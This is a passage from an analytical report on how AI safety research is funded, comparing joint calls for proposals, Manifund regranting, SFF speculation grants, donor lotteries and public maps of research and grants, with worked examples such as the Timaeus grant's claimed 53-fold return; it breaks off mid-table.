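A funder can publish a list without partners, as Coefficient Giving did for Project Tailwind, which opened in September 2026. Since it doesn't have to agree on terms with anyone, it can keep the call open until it finds a suitable founder and support the same organisation from its first pilot to a very large programme. The Alignment Project, by contrast, closed applications after six weeks and has no agreed source of money for the next stage.

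Joint backing gives applicants more than one chance of funding from a single application. A founder rejected by Coefficient's staff has to apply again elsewhere, whereas in the Alignment Project another partner can in principle see merit in a proposal that AISI would not fund. Partners also provide different kinds of support. A company can supply computing that a university couldn't afford, and an investor can back a startup that a charity would struggle to fund. Sharing the review also helps small funders such as AISTOF, which could never review 800 applications itself.

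If all the partners rely on the same shortlist, they add little independent judgement. By the time partners score the full proposals, AISI's sponsors have already removed most of the applications. The partners could fix this with little extra work by letting each partner advance a few rejected applications to the second stage.

A joint call is probably better than Tailwind for an agenda that needs people from a new discipline, because it can offer academics small grants without asking them to start an organisation. Tailwind is better once somebody is ready to build an organisation around an idea, since the founder knows who might fund it if the pilot works.

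### What a list can miss

A funder can list only topics it can already describe. The most neglected agendas may be ones nobody at AISI has thought of, and a detailed list could make them harder to fund by drawing attention to the listed topics instead.

AISI tried to address this by inviting proposals outside its list, as long as they addressed one of its two broad goals. It also pointed applicants to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research. An open clause like this is easy to add and worth having. However, every applicant still had to choose one of AISI's areas on the form, and the reviewers' guidance on relevance favoured work that advanced the listed priorities. Reviewers with hundreds of applications to read in a week will probably also find it easier to approve a good proposal on a familiar topic.

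Sorting the topics by discipline may do more than the open clause, because researchers bring methods that the people who wrote the list might not have considered. Yonatan Kahn, a physicist in Toronto, won one of CIFAR's grants to generate training data from simulated particle physics. Since the researchers know exactly how they produced the data, they can check whether a model has learned the underlying quantities or just a pattern that happens to fit. Few AI safety funders would probably ask for that, but it answers a question about learning that they care about.

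### Would the work have happened anyway?

Applicants have an incentive to describe their existing work in the funder's terms. Bergemann and Morris were experts in information design before AISI asked for it, and Silverstein had already helped develop the training method that her project will test. But reusing an existing method isn't a problem if the researcher learns something new about safety. Silverstein and Ganguli plan to check whether more predictable training lets them steer a model towards better behaviour, which someone who only wanted faster training would have no reason to do.

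The sponsors can help catch relabelled work because they spend weeks asking shortlisted applicants how their projects would make AI safer. But applicants might learn to give better answers without changing their research. AISI has used a more direct safeguard in its separate Challenge Fund, which it finances alone. UK AISI's *Grants* states that applicants should offer research that "would not otherwise occur". Future joint calls should include the same condition and ask applicants what they would do if turned down.

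Some of the partners' money would probably also have gone to AI safety without a joint call. Google DeepMind wrote that the multi-agent call also advances existing programmes at Schmidt Sciences and ARIA, and CIFAR counts its four projects as part of a research programme that already had twelve.

Whether a partner's money increases exploration, though, depends on which agendas it would otherwise have supported. Moving $1m from a tenth interpretability team to the first test of an idea from game theory increases exploration without raising total spending, whereas adding $1m of new money for an eleventh interpretability team raises spending but hardly changes exploration. OpenAI argued that outside researchers should pursue theoretical and "blue-sky" ideas that might not suit any one organisation's plans, while AI companies concentrate on work that needs their best models. If OpenAI divides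 its own spending this way, its £5.6m probably paid for work its safety staff would not have done.

### When a listed topic draws no good proposal

A topic listed in a call for proposals can easily receive no funding. About 7.5% of the Alignment Project's applicants won grants. If each proposal independently had that chance, a topic with three proposals would have a 79% chance of receiving no money, and one with ten would have a 46% chance. The published rules of the Alignment Project and the multi-agent call don't reserve money for individual topics, so money not spent on one topic goes to the others.

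AISI was responsible for running a fair competition, and its sponsors follow the projects it funded, but the rules don't make anyone responsible for finding a better applicant when a topic is left without a project. They also don't guarantee that other funders will see the results of the tests that do happen. Grantees send AISI a final report, but AISI decides on publication restrictions case by case, and grantees whose projects have private investors may have commercial reasons to keep findings secret.

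Naming a topic in a call therefore does not make anyone responsible for it, and could even do some harm. A funder that saw the human test of debate on AISI's list in 2025 might reasonably have left it to AISI, while AISI might have been relying on somebody to apply.

AISI could prevent much of this confusion with information it already has. Applicants had to select an area, so it knows how many proposals each area attracted, how many were shortlisted and how many won grants. If it published those numbers and a list of specific problems that nobody had taken on, other funders could see which areas and problems were neglected. It could also hold some money back after the round for the few problems it considers most important, and pay a staff member to recruit researchers for them.

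## Regranting and donor lotteries

Regranting and donor lotteries let individuals decide where money goes, so they can fund agendas that a funder doesn't know about and couldn't list in a call for proposals. In regranting, a funder gives separate budgets to many people, who make grants on their own judgement. In a donor lottery, donors pool their money and a random draw picks one of them to decide where all of it goes. Researchers with an unusual agenda then have to convince only one person who already has money to give, but that person may not be looking for unusual agendas.

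### Regranting at Manifund

The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to a cryptocurrency exchange, gave discretionary budgets to more than 100 people in 2022. According to Manifund, the fund considered regranting the most promising of the methods it tried, though it was less than a year old and few of the grants could have produced results by then. The regrantors judged projects separately, but all their money came from the fund, so they lost their budgets at once when the exchange collapsed that November and the fund shut down.

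Manifund started its regranting programme in 2023, mostly with $1.5m from an anonymous donor. For the 2025 programme, it offered each regrantor at least $100,000 (Manifund, 2025). Each regrantor chooses grants alone and publishes the reasons for them. Manifund handles the contracts and payments, and can get money to a grantee within a week. Donors can fund the whole programme, add to the budget of a regrantor they trust, or nominate a new regrantor.

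Manifund gives up most of its control once it hands out budgets, so its main decision is whom to invite. It looks for people with a record of spotting good projects early, who hear about new ones through their ordinary work and can spare at least five hours a month. It also tries to choose people from different cities, subjects, kinds of organisation and competing AI companies. It mostly avoids people who can already direct a funder's money, but it made an exception for Aidan O'Gara of Longview, who could use a Manifund budget for projects that Longview might not want to endorse publicly. Longview also rarely considers grants below $200,000, which rules out most pilots.

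Regrantors who make exciting grants can get more money. Manifund once raised two regrantors' budgets by $50,000 each. In its appeal for the next programme, Manifund (2026) proposed giving $100,000 each to 10–15 regrantors if it raised $2m. With $5m, it would give $200,000 each to 15 people with a good record and $50,000 each to 20 others. The larger programme would add many new opinions, but a $50,000 budget pays for one small pilot at most.

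Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. This seems plausible, because a new regrantor can start with the two or three people they know to be underfunded. The advantage should shrink as the budget grows and the regrantor has to judge strangers, so funders have a reason to add regrantors before making each budget much bigger.

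Manifund is also inviting people with at least $50,000 of their own to join as regrantors. Many of its best regrantors have worked at AI companies, and some of them can now afford to fund grants themselves. Adding self-funded regrantors would give the programme more independent sources of money as well as more independent opinions, which the FTX programme lacked.

### What the regrantors chose

Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists all 331 grants the regranting programme has made, which total $5.1m and went to 201 projects. In the 2025 cycle, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026, 13 regrantors gave about $2m in 146 grants. More than half of the money went to eight projects.

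| Project | Regrants, 2025 cycle | Regrantors | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | $365,000 | 5 | Strategy research on the arrival of superintelligent AI |
| Lyptus Research | $150,000 | 1 | New AI safety research group in Sydney |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $135,000 | 4 | Online forums and a conference venue |
| Apart Research | $115,000 | 4 | Training for new researchers |
| Feature film | $100,000 | 2 | A story about people gradually losing control to AI |
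| AI Digest | $97,000 | 4 | Interactive demonstrations of AI |
| Acausal research | $80,000 | 3 | How AIs should act towards agents they cannot contact |
| Asterisk fellowship | $70,000 | 2 | Support for people who blog about AI |

Few committees would have chosen the film or the acausal research. The cycle's smaller grants include $30,000 for work on getting AI to care about animals. In an earlier essay, *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a regrantor gave a good reason for making an exploratory grant of $25,000 to the organisation: its "blue sky" research might have a low chance of paying off but could be critical if the more popular approaches fail.

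Most of the eight largest projects were for communication, training or shared infrastructure, and none mainly tested a neglected technical agenda. About half of the 146 grants were for $5,000 or less. That can pay for a student to attend a conference or for some computing, but it usually isn't enough to test a new agenda.

Nearly two-thirds of the money went to projects that more than one regrantor supported. Some of this overlap makes sense, because Forethought could use more money than most regrantors had. But it also means that the 13 regrantors' separate budgets funded a less varied set of projects than their number suggests.

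Even a regrantor with a particular agenda in mind may not stick to it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wanted to spend his budget on individuals studying whether AI systems scheme against their users. He later gave $25,000, about half of what he had left, to Lightcone Infrastructure, and acknowledged that this wasn't the kind of grant he had planned. He may well have been right to change his mind, but if another funder had stopped looking for people who study scheming because Hobbhahn was funding them, some of those people could have gone without funding.

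Manifund publishes more about its grants than most funders do, but its list doesn't include outcomes. Readers can't tell from it how many regrants succeeded, or how many failed in a way that taught other funders something. The list would still be a good starting point for a review, because it includes forgotten grants as well as famous ones.

### The Timaeus grant and its 53-fold return

Manifund's best-known success began in August 2023, when four regrantors together gave $143,000 to a small team that later became Timaeus. Its Manifund proposal was for a six-month study of whether a new agenda called developmental interpretability was viable. Many interpretability researchers study a network after training, but this team wanted to watch the network's internal structure form during training. It expected much of that structure to appear in sudden shifts called phase transitions. The team had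 also applied to SFF and Lightspeed Grants, an earlier programme run by the people behind Lightcone Commons, but hadn't yet secured any money when it made the proposal.

This was close to an ideal exploratory grant. Richardson (2025) wrote in *Reviewing AI safety regranting* that success meant finding out whether the agenda was worth pursuing, rather than producing important research straight away. Evan Hubinger, one of the regrantors, had mentored Jesse Hoogland, one of the team's leaders, so he knew more about Hoogland's work than most funders could have learned from an application.

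SFF gave Timaeus $455,000 later that year, and Coefficient Giving gave it $2m and $1.5m in 2025. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, which also drew researchers from UK AISI's alignment team. Coefficient then gave Resolution $160m.

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) asks what the regrantors would have earned if Timaeus had been a startup. The calculation has four steps:

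1. Timaeus raised $599,700 from all donors in 2023.
2. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's $160m, which is $32m.
3. Dividing $32m by $599,700 gives a 53-fold return.
4. The regrantors' $143,000 would therefore be worth $7.6m, which is more than the $5.2m Manifund had budgeted for regranting since 2023.

The calculation assumes that Timaeus would have sold the same fraction of itself to donors every year. If donors paid 53 times as much for that fraction in 2026, the whole organisation must have been worth 53 times as much. But early investors normally own a smaller share after each new funding round, and Manifund doesn't adjust for this. If Timaeus had sold 20% of itself every year, the sales in 2024, 2025 and 2026 would have cut the first investors' stake to 51% of its original size.

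The full $160m isn't guaranteed either. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108m as the base grant and $52m as conditional on hiring and computing needs. However, Manifund may have given Timaeus too little credit, because roughly half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus.

| Assumptions | Return on 2023 donations | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|---|
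| Manifund's own | 53-fold | $7.6m |
| Only the $108m base grant | 36-fold | $5.15m |
| $160m, with 20% of Timaeus sold each year | 27-fold | $3.9m |
| $108m, with 20% of Timaeus sold each year | 18-fold | $2.6m |
| Manifund's own, but 50% of the credit to Timaeus | 133-fold | $19.1m |

All of these returns are large, so a donor who cares about raising money for Timaeus should be pleased with any of them. But the claim that this grant would repay the whole regranting budget depends heavily on guesses. For example, if Timaeus had sold more than about 12% of itself each year, the grant would not repay the budget even with the full $160m.

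The calculation also doesn't show that regranting works better than other tools. It treats all donations in 2023 as one funding round, so SFF's $455,000 earned the same 53-fold return and would now be worth about $24m. SFF made that grant a few months after the regrantors made theirs, through a quite different process.

The regrantors mostly added speed. Richardson, who worked for Manifund, thought Timaeus would probably have received the later money anyway, but that the regrants brought it into existence several months sooner. Hoogland also said that they let the team start months earlier, and thought that the regrantors' public support had helped persuade SFF. A few months could matter a lot when AI is advancing so quickly, but they are worth much less than the entire organisation, which the 53-fold return measures.

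According to Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting*, Rachel Weinberg and Ryan Kidd added money because Hubinger had endorsed the project. The four regrantors therefore did not reach the same view independently. The added money helped make the grant big enough for a proper test, but the reliance on Hubinger's endorsement means that the case depended mainly on him knowing the right person. That is a good argument for choosing well-connected regrantors, but a weaker one for expecting many of them to find projects like this.

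A bigger problem is that the calculation counts an agenda as a success only if a large funder later pays for it. Suppose the six-month study had found that phase transitions hardly matter, and the team had published this and moved on. Other funders could have avoided spending millions on the agenda, but the regrantors' return would have been zero. It would also have been zero if the agenda had worked but Coefficient had never funded it. Manifund wants its regrantors to find opportunities that the largest funder misses, so it shouldn't use that funder's later approval as its main measure of success.

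The research itself is better evidence. Timaeus (2024) listed what it had been unsure about, including whether anyone could estimate the central quantities of singular learning theory (the mathematics behind the agenda) in realistically sized models. Researchers can answer that question whether or not a funder is impressed. In a later funding proposal, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, Timaeus told donors that the first project had validated the approach. Richardson agreed, but admitted to not being well placed to judge the agenda.

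The first answers came from the team that wanted more money and from an employee of its funder. In the original proposal, the team had also said it expected to confirm that the agenda was viable, but not what result would count against it. Manifund could have paid an outside specialist a few thousand dollars to write down a test at the start and check the results at the end. That would have added little to a $143,000 grant and given other funders more reason to trust the answer.

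Manifund also picked Timaeus out of 201 projects after seeing how they had turned out. Its 2026 appeal describes six successes, which together received about 15% of the money regrantors have given. Judging a risky portfolio by its best results is reasonable, because a few large successes can outweigh many failures. But any funder that has made hundreds of grants can find six good ones, so donors also need to know how this record compares with what other funders achieved with the same amount of money.

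One of the smaller successes may better show the value of regranting. In October 2023 Joel Becker gave $7,200 to Rob Long, who studies whether AI systems could be conscious. The grant paid for five weeks of research, time he would otherwise have spent applying for jobs. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2m and has tested an Anthropic model for signs that its welfare might matter. Few foundations would process a grant that small, but it let Long continue working on a neglected agenda for less than some foundations typically spend investigating a grant.

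### Budgets that refill

SFF runs a larger programme of the same kind, called speculation grants. About 40 people, known as speculators, have a combined budget of roughly $20m from Jaan Tallinn (SFF, 2025). Any of them can approve a grant alone, sometimes within a week of the request.

Speculators also control most of the access to SFF's main process. SFF (2026) guarantees applicants a place in the next grant round only if a speculator has given them a grant, and over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds came from applicants with such a grant. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because an applicant has to convince only one of the 40 speculators.

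Manifund uses its own judgment to decide which regrantors deserve more money, but SFF uses a formula. After each round, SFF adds money to a speculator's budget according to how highly the round's evaluators rate the speculator's grants. In SFF's example, a speculator named Alice starts with $200,000 and gives $50,000 to an institute, which leaves $150,000. The evaluators judge that her grant did as much good as $33,000 would have done if every dollar had been as valuable as the round's most valuable dollar. Tallinn has set aside enough to pay speculators three times this value, so Alice receives $99,000 and her budget rises to $249,000.

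Now suppose Alice is choosing between two other $50,000 grants. One would fund an established team, and she is confident the evaluators will value it at $40,000. The other would fund an untested pilot, which has a 15% chance of getting the full $50,000 from the evaluators and otherwise gets nothing.

| | Established team | Untested pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' average valuation | $40,000 | $7,500 |
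| Average refill at three times that value | $120,000 | $22,500 |
| Average change in Alice's budget | +$70,000 | −$27,500 |

SFF lets Alice fund the pilot anyway, and she might think it's the better grant. But speculators who often do this will have less and less to give, while those who predict the evaluators well will have more. SFF advises speculators who want a bigger budget to make grants that the next round will consider highly valuable.

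Waiting for the pilot's results wouldn't help much, because the next round will often end before the pilot does. In that case, the evaluators will be judging how promising the project looks, and Alice will be rewarded for agreeing with them. She will get no reward if the pilot fails a year later in a useful way.

This is less of a problem for agendas that the evaluators haven't heard of. A speculator who finds an unknown researcher early and convinces the evaluators gets the full refill. The formula discourages only grants that the evaluators would still reject after a proper look, including those where the speculator is right and the evaluators are wrong.

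Refilling also removes a reason to wait for other funders, a habit that Manifund calls "funder chicken". A small funder normally wastes money if it supports a project that a large funder would have supported a month later. With a refill, the small funder gets its money back and the project starts earlier. A commenter on Manifund's essay suggested extending this to the whole field by having Coefficient use part of each grant to repay whichever small funder had gone first. That would speed up projects Coefficient likes but wouldn't help the agendas it rejects.

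Some evidence suggests that speculators and evaluators usually agree. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommended about $34m in its 2025 round, reports that speculation grants that year exceeded what the evaluators later recommended for the same organisations by $0.59m in total. But a speculator can stay within the recommendation by starting with a small grant, so this doesn't show that the two groups had the same priorities.

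Lightcone Commons has a simpler version, in which funders can give budgets to "direct grantors" who make grants immediately. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round also funds that project, the first $10,000 goes back into the grantor's budget. The budget doesn't grow by default, which weakens the incentive to favor popular projects. Lightcone also encourages funders to raise the budgets of grantors whose projects turn out to be highly impactful, and to refund part of any grant to a project that the next round almost funded.

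Credit for near misses helps unusual projects only somewhat. Suppose a $50,000 pilot has a 15% chance of full support in the next round and a 35% chance of narrowly missing out. Without credit for near misses, the grantor gets back $7,500 on average. If funders refund half of the grant after a near miss, the average rises to $16,250. A conventional $50,000 project with an 80% chance of full support would return $40,000 on average, even without that credit.

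Manifund reports that Lightcone now hopes to hold a round every month. Grantors would get their money back sooner, but evaluators would have even less time to see a pilot's results. Funders could correct for this by holding back some refill money for a year and awarding it to grantors whose projects had produced a clear public result, positive or negative. This would take more work than using the next round's ratings, but it would reward exploration directly.

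### How a donor lottery works

In a donor lottery, each donor's chance of directing the whole pot equals their share of it. A donor who contributes c to a pot of P therefore directs (c/P) × P = c on average, the same amount as if they had given alone. The lottery doesn't change the size of the pot or how much anyone gives, but it lets one person decide where all the money goes.

Suppose ten donors have $10,000 each and careful research takes 40 hours. If they all did the research, they would spend 400 hours on grants worth $100,000. In a lottery, only the winner does the research, so the group spends 40 hours, an average of four per donor.

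A donor lottery also makes the research more likely to happen. If the research takes 40 hours and each donor values their time at $50 an hour, it costs $2,000. Suppose it makes a grant 10% more useful. For a donor with $10,000, that improvement is worth $1,000, so it makes more sense to follow a popular adviser. For a lottery winner with $100,000, it is worth $10,000, so the research is worthwhile. The lottery can therefore lead one donor to do the research when all ten would otherwise have relied on someone else's opinion.

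A donor lottery doesn't change how much money each participant directs on average. A donor might worry about losing to someone with bad judgement, but that person would have spent their own money badly anyway. The lottery makes the possible outcomes more extreme without favouring anyone's views, and these extremes matter little because $100,000 is a small part of the field's budget.

Whether the lottery increases exploration depends on the size of the test. Suppose each of the ten donors has an independent 20% chance of liking a certain agenda. With or without a lottery, the agenda gets $20,000 on average. If a useful test costs $100,000, all ten donors would have to like it when they give separately, and the chance of that is about one in ten million. In the lottery, the chance is 20%. But if a useful test costs only $20,000, two donors are enough. The chance that at least two like the agenda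 is 62%, so giving separately is better for this agenda, provided that those donors find each other's grants. (The lottery winner would have $80,000 left, which could pay for four more tests of other agendas.)

Donor lotteries should appeal to small donors most as a way to fund tests they could never afford alone, such as paying an agent foundations researcher for a year. The pot doesn't refill, so the winner doesn't have to please anyone to get more money. This gives the winner more freedom than an SFF speculator has, but it also means the winner faces no penalty for careless grants.

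Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano organised the first of these lotteries at the end of 2016 for donors in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to give. Timothy Telleen-Lawton won the pot of $45,650 and is now one of the smaller funders on Lightcone Commons. The Centre for Effective Altruism ran another lottery in 2017. Adam Gleave, who later co-founded FAR AI, won $100,000 in it. He gave most of the money to ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, and smaller amounts to organisations including AI Impacts, which researches how AI might develop. Giving What We Can later took over the lotteries.

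These early draws therefore paid for very little AI safety research, and they provide almost no evidence about whether a winner would explore neglected agendas. Manifund's November list of AI safety funders doesn't include a lottery, so donors who want one for AI safety may have to organise it themselves. They would need a charity to hold the money, a trustworthy source of randomness, and perhaps a wealthy backer to buy any unsold chances so the pot reaches a useful size.

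### Leaving coverage to chance

Like SFF's evaluators, regrantors with separate budgets make it more likely that somebody will back an unusual agenda. Regranting is therefore useful when funders don't know which agendas they are missing.

Regranting works less well when funders already know which agendas are neglected. If 13 regrantors, each with enough money to test one agenda, choose at random from 13 neglected agendas without talking to each other, they will leave between four and five untested on average, because some will pick the same one. If they agreed on who would take which, they could test all 13. Real regrantors can see each other's public grants, which should help them avoid accidental duplication. But a public grant can also attract other regrantors to the same project, as happened with Timaeus. A second grant isn't always wasteful, since a promising pilot may need more money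 or a second team to check the result, but it doesn't help the agendas that nobody chose.

A lottery offers even less certainty about which agendas will be funded. Nobody knows who will allocate the money until the draw, and other funders may then wait months to learn whether the winner is interested in a particular agenda.

Regranting and donor lotteries both make a particular person responsible for each grant, which is useful, but they make nobody responsible for an agenda that gets no grant. Manifund partly addresses this when it chooses regrantors to cover different subjects. If it invites an agent foundations researcher, it can reasonably hope for grants in that field, but the researcher is free to fund something else, such as a film.

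A donor could fix this without a new institution. Manifund already lets donors nominate a regrantor and choose whose budget to increase. A donor who wanted to test agent foundations could offer $200,000 to a regrantor who believed in it, on condition that the regrantor spend the money on that agenda and publish what the grantees found. The regrantor would still choose the people and projects, where personal knowledge helps most, and other funders would know who was covering the agenda.

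## Shared maps of research and grants

A donor who wants to pay a regrantor to test a neglected agenda first has to find a neglected agenda. Several groups publish maps of AI safety that could help. Some show who works on each agenda, others show who has funded what, and a few include hints about what funders plan to fund next. Those plans are the hardest information to find, but a funder needs them to work out what the others will leave unfunded.

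### Three staff and four funders

Researchers on the learning-theoretic agenda are trying to build one mathematical theory of agents that covers both people and AI systems, and to define what it means for one agent to be aligned with another. The 2025 Shallow Review estimates that the agenda has the equivalent of three full-time staff and names at least four funders: SFF, ARIA, the UK AI Security Institute and Coefficient Giving.

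A donor can't tell from the staff count and the list of funders whether anyone else will pay for a fourth good researcher if one turns up. A donor who saw only the staff count would probably decide that the agenda needs money, while one who saw only the list of funders might decide that it has plenty.

The answer can decide whether a grant is worthwhile. The hypothetical $200,000 pilot from earlier is worth funding only if the chance that somebody else will pay for it is below about 87%. A funder who puts that chance at 90% and then learns that four others have paid for similar work may not know whether to raise or lower the estimate. If those four announced that they had no plans to pay again, the estimate would fall close to zero and the decision to fund the pilot would be easy.

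### How the Shallow Review counts people

To make the review, Arb Research collected more than 3,000 links, including every post published that year on the Alignment Forum (a website for technical discussion) and papers by about 120 AI safety researchers. A language model filtered out links that looked irrelevant, and the team went through the rest by hand and kept about 800. The team had little expertise in most of the agendas and spent only about two hours on each entry, but it asked 50 technical researchers to check the parts they knew.

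For each agenda, the table has a summary, a count of outputs, and the names of some researchers and funders. Many entries also have a staff estimate and a guess at how pessimistic the agenda's assumptions are. The review doesn't collect funding amounts.

| Agenda | Aim | Estimated full-time staff | Outputs listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Work out which parts of a network perform which computations | 100–200 | 33 |
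| Sparse coding | Rewrite a model's internal activity as recognisable features | 50–100 | 44 |
| Control | Get useful work safely from AIs that may be working against their users | 5–50 | 22 |
| Brain-like AGI safety | Find out how the brain produces social and moral instincts | 1–5 | 6 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Build a mathematical theory of agents and alignment | 3 | 6 |
| Agent foundations | Define ideas such as "agent" and "goal" precisely | No estimate | 10 |

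Reverse engineering has at least 30 times as many people working on it as the learning-theoretic agenda, and no plausible error would reverse their order. Smaller differences are much less reliable. Control could have five people or 50, and there is no estimate for agent foundations, which people often call neglected.

The figures' imprecision matters more than their age. The review covers work up to 30 November 2025 and estimates that the field grows by around 20% a year. At that rate, 100–200 people would become 120–240 after a year. Arb Research has talked about replacing the annual editions with a map that updates in real time.

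A bigger problem is that the staff counts depend on where Arb Research draws the boundaries between agendas. If it had combined the learning-theoretic agenda with tiling agents (how a system that modifies itself can stay aligned) and natural abstractions (how different minds arrive at the same concepts), the combined entry would have 5–23 staff instead of the three listed for the learning-theoretic agenda alone. The work would look less neglected even though the same people were doing it. Even that range could be too high, because the same person can appear under several agendas. For example, the table lists Abram Demski under both tiling agents and agent foundations.

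The categories also change between editions. In 2025, Arb Research replaced its main division between "control" and "understanding" with one between methods that treat a model as a black box and methods that look inside it. It also split and merged many agendas, so someone comparing editions could mistake a change in categories for a new gap in research.

The review is probably least useful for finding the agendas an exploratory funder most wants to find. Arb Research acknowledges that the review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that people can write papers about. An untested idea may have no papers and therefore no entry. The review's "graveyard" of inactive agendas helps a funder tell abandoned ideas from untried ones, but the funder still has to find out why researchers abandoned an agenda.

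Small entries can also contain mistakes that few people can notice. Someone from AE Studio, a company that looks for overlooked alignment ideas, reported that the review listed three of the company's outputs under invented titles, along with a critique of its work that didn't exist. Arb Research wrote the review itself but used language models to extract details from the links.

*More AI safety research and project ideas I haven't seen*, a 2026 list, calls for a live database of how many people work on each proposed intervention and how much time they spend on it. Its author couldn't find one. Such a database would fill in the blank cells and narrow the wide ranges, but a funder would still have to guess what other funders planned.

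### What grant records leave out

Manifund launched Trace, a public database of past grants, in August 2026. According to *Announcing Trace*, the database covers $2.8bn of AI safety funding since 2003, in more than 4,500 grants from over 700 funders to over 1,800 recipients. When a funder doesn't publish a figure, Manifund enters a rough estimate and marks it as one.

Funders can use Trace to check whether an applicant has already raised money. They can look up an organisation or a funder, or break the totals down by cause area. The announcement doesn't mention a breakdown by research agenda. Without one, a user who wanted to find the total funding for sparse coding would have to know which recipients work on it and how they divide their time.

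The public lists that such databases draw on omit some of the largest grants. Manifund found that Coefficient Giving's own database leaves out its $160m grant to Resolution, its grant of more than $70m to Redwood Research, and $10m for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Together, these grants total more than $240m, about as much as all the grants the database lists for Coefficient's main AI fund in 2026.

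Trace's entry for AISTOF is mostly unitemised, which leaves a similar gap of about $43m. Records for the most recent months also tend to be incomplete. In two weeks, EA Funds added seven back-dated grants to the Long-Term Future Fund's public list, raising the fund's recorded giving for 2026 from $0.3m to $0.69m.

### Is interpretability short of money?

A genealogy of AI safety research, published in 2026, shows how much missing grants and the choice of categories can matter. Its author collected 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, compared the grants for each research direction with the number of related papers, and concluded that money and attention are systematically mismatched. The most striking case was interpretability, which received about 37 times the attention its grants would predict.

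However, the genealogy lists only $1.04m in interpretability grants over the whole period. Coefficient gave Timaeus, a single interpretability group, $3.5m in 2025 alone. The genealogy includes the $143,000 that Manifund's regrantors gave Timaeus, but as seed money, which the author leaves out of the grant total. The author also counts the $50m invested in Goodfire, an interpretability company, separately from grants, because investors expect a return. The salaries that AI companies pay their own interpretability researchers aren't grants either.

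Staff counts should have raised suspicions. If 100 people work on reverse engineering and each costs $100,000 a year, which is probably an underestimate, they need $10m a year in funding.

By contrast, the genealogy overstates funding for evaluations, which test what AI systems can do and how they behave. It lists $96.7m for evaluations, but $66m of that is for the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes and the EU AI Office. These bodies also do other work, so at least some of their money belongs in other categories.

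| Method of counting | Interpretability | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| The genealogy's own | $1.0m | $96.7m |
| Add Coefficient's 2025 grants to Timaeus | $4.5m | $96.7m |
| Also leave out the three government bodies | $4.5m | $30.7m |
| Also add the investment in Goodfire | $54.5m | $30.7m |

Evaluations have 93 times as much money as interpretability in the top row, but only a little over half as much in the bottom row. A donor who relied on the top row could easily send money to interpretability, which is one of the most crowded parts of the field. The bottom row isn't correct either, because Goodfire's investors are also paying for a business.

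Categories can hide gaps as well as create them. The largest flow of money in the genealogy is $326m for fieldbuilding, which includes fellowships for researchers who then work on many different agendas. The total would be the same if those grants had trained a hundred interpretability researchers and nobody in agent foundations.

### Looking for a map of intentions

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, commissioned Michael Dickens to review the AI safety field and find neglected projects. His report covers 34 areas and 77 organisations. Dickens had three months and narrowed the search to advocacy about extinction risk from AI and to making advanced AI go well for animals.

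Dickens left out technical research partly because it had more money and partly because many grantmakers were already looking for neglected technical directions. The report listed four that had recently called for proposals: the UK AI Security Institute, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with a safety fund.

This guess about what other funders would do was soon out of date. By November 2026, the UK institute had closed the Alignment Project to applications, the Future of Life Institute's only open programme was for people who make online content about AI safety, and the Frontier Model Forum's fund appeared to be winding down. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was inviting proposals for training, events and new organisations, but had no general call for technical projects. Dickens claimed no special expertise in technical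 research and may still have been right to skip it. But a donor who read the report in 2026 and assumed that others were covering technical gaps would have been relying on calls that had mostly ended.

Manifund's Funder Bulletin, which lists open calls as well as expected giving, is more current and probably the closest thing to a public map of funders' intentions. AISafety.com also keeps a database of funders, and *New AI safety funding newsletter* describes its plan to send out new opportunities and approaching deadlines about twice a month. The database and newsletter help an agent foundations researcher find somewhere to apply, but they are much less useful to a donor who wants to know whether anyone plans to support agent foundations, because they list funders rather than agendas.

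Funders' stated plans can also mislead. Manifund reports that the Navigation Fund, the foundation of technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, announced that it was giving $20m a year to AI safety. The money seems never to have arrived, and the figure has disappeared from the foundation's website. Any work that other funders had left to the Navigation Fund would have gone unfunded.

Lightcone Commons gives funders the most detailed view of funding intentions, because they can see what each evaluator proposes to support. But it covers only one round at a time, and only projects that somebody has put forward.

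*We're building grantmaking.ai* describes a plan to make similar information public. Each organisation or researcher would have a profile showing how long their money will last, how much they want to raise and where their applications to other funders stand. The founders complain that outsiders can't tell whether a project has all the money it needs or "desperately needs $30K to survive another quarter".

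The site tested the idea with a $1m grant round, which closed in July 2026. The round received 581 applications. The site screened out 143, reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 received grants averaging about $30,000. So at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from the round. Funding all 91 at the average amount would have cost about $2.8m.

For a donor, 58 endorsed projects are in some ways more useful than a list of neglected agendas, because each project has someone who wants to do the work. Lightcone Commons also imports applications from the site, so its funders can fund projects that the first round missed. However, some of the 58 may have found money since, and applicants have a reason to be vague about a large grant they expect to get elsewhere. The site also can't show an agenda that nobody has applied to work on. Its founders hoped to distribute about $1m a month if the first round went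 well, but they had not announced a second round by 1 November.

### When a map discourages exploration

Even accurate information can make people explore less. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) names this problem after the person who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is there.

In their model, people choose among projects of unknown value in two rounds. After the first round, everyone sees the value of each project chosen, and in the second round they can all switch to the best one. In one example, five people choose among five projects, each with a 70% chance of being worth nothing, a 10% chance of being worth 6, and a 20% chance of being worth 15.

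Now suppose a map shows that one project is worth 6. An unknown project is worth 3.6 on average, so testing one means giving up 2.4 in the first round. The test has a 20% chance of finding a project worth 15, which would gain the tester 9 in the second round, or 1.8 on average. Since 1.8 is less than 2.4, everyone chooses the known project in both rounds. But all five people would benefit from a discovery, so one test would gain the group 9 on average, far more than the 2.4 the tester gives up.

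| Situation | Average total per person |
|---|---|
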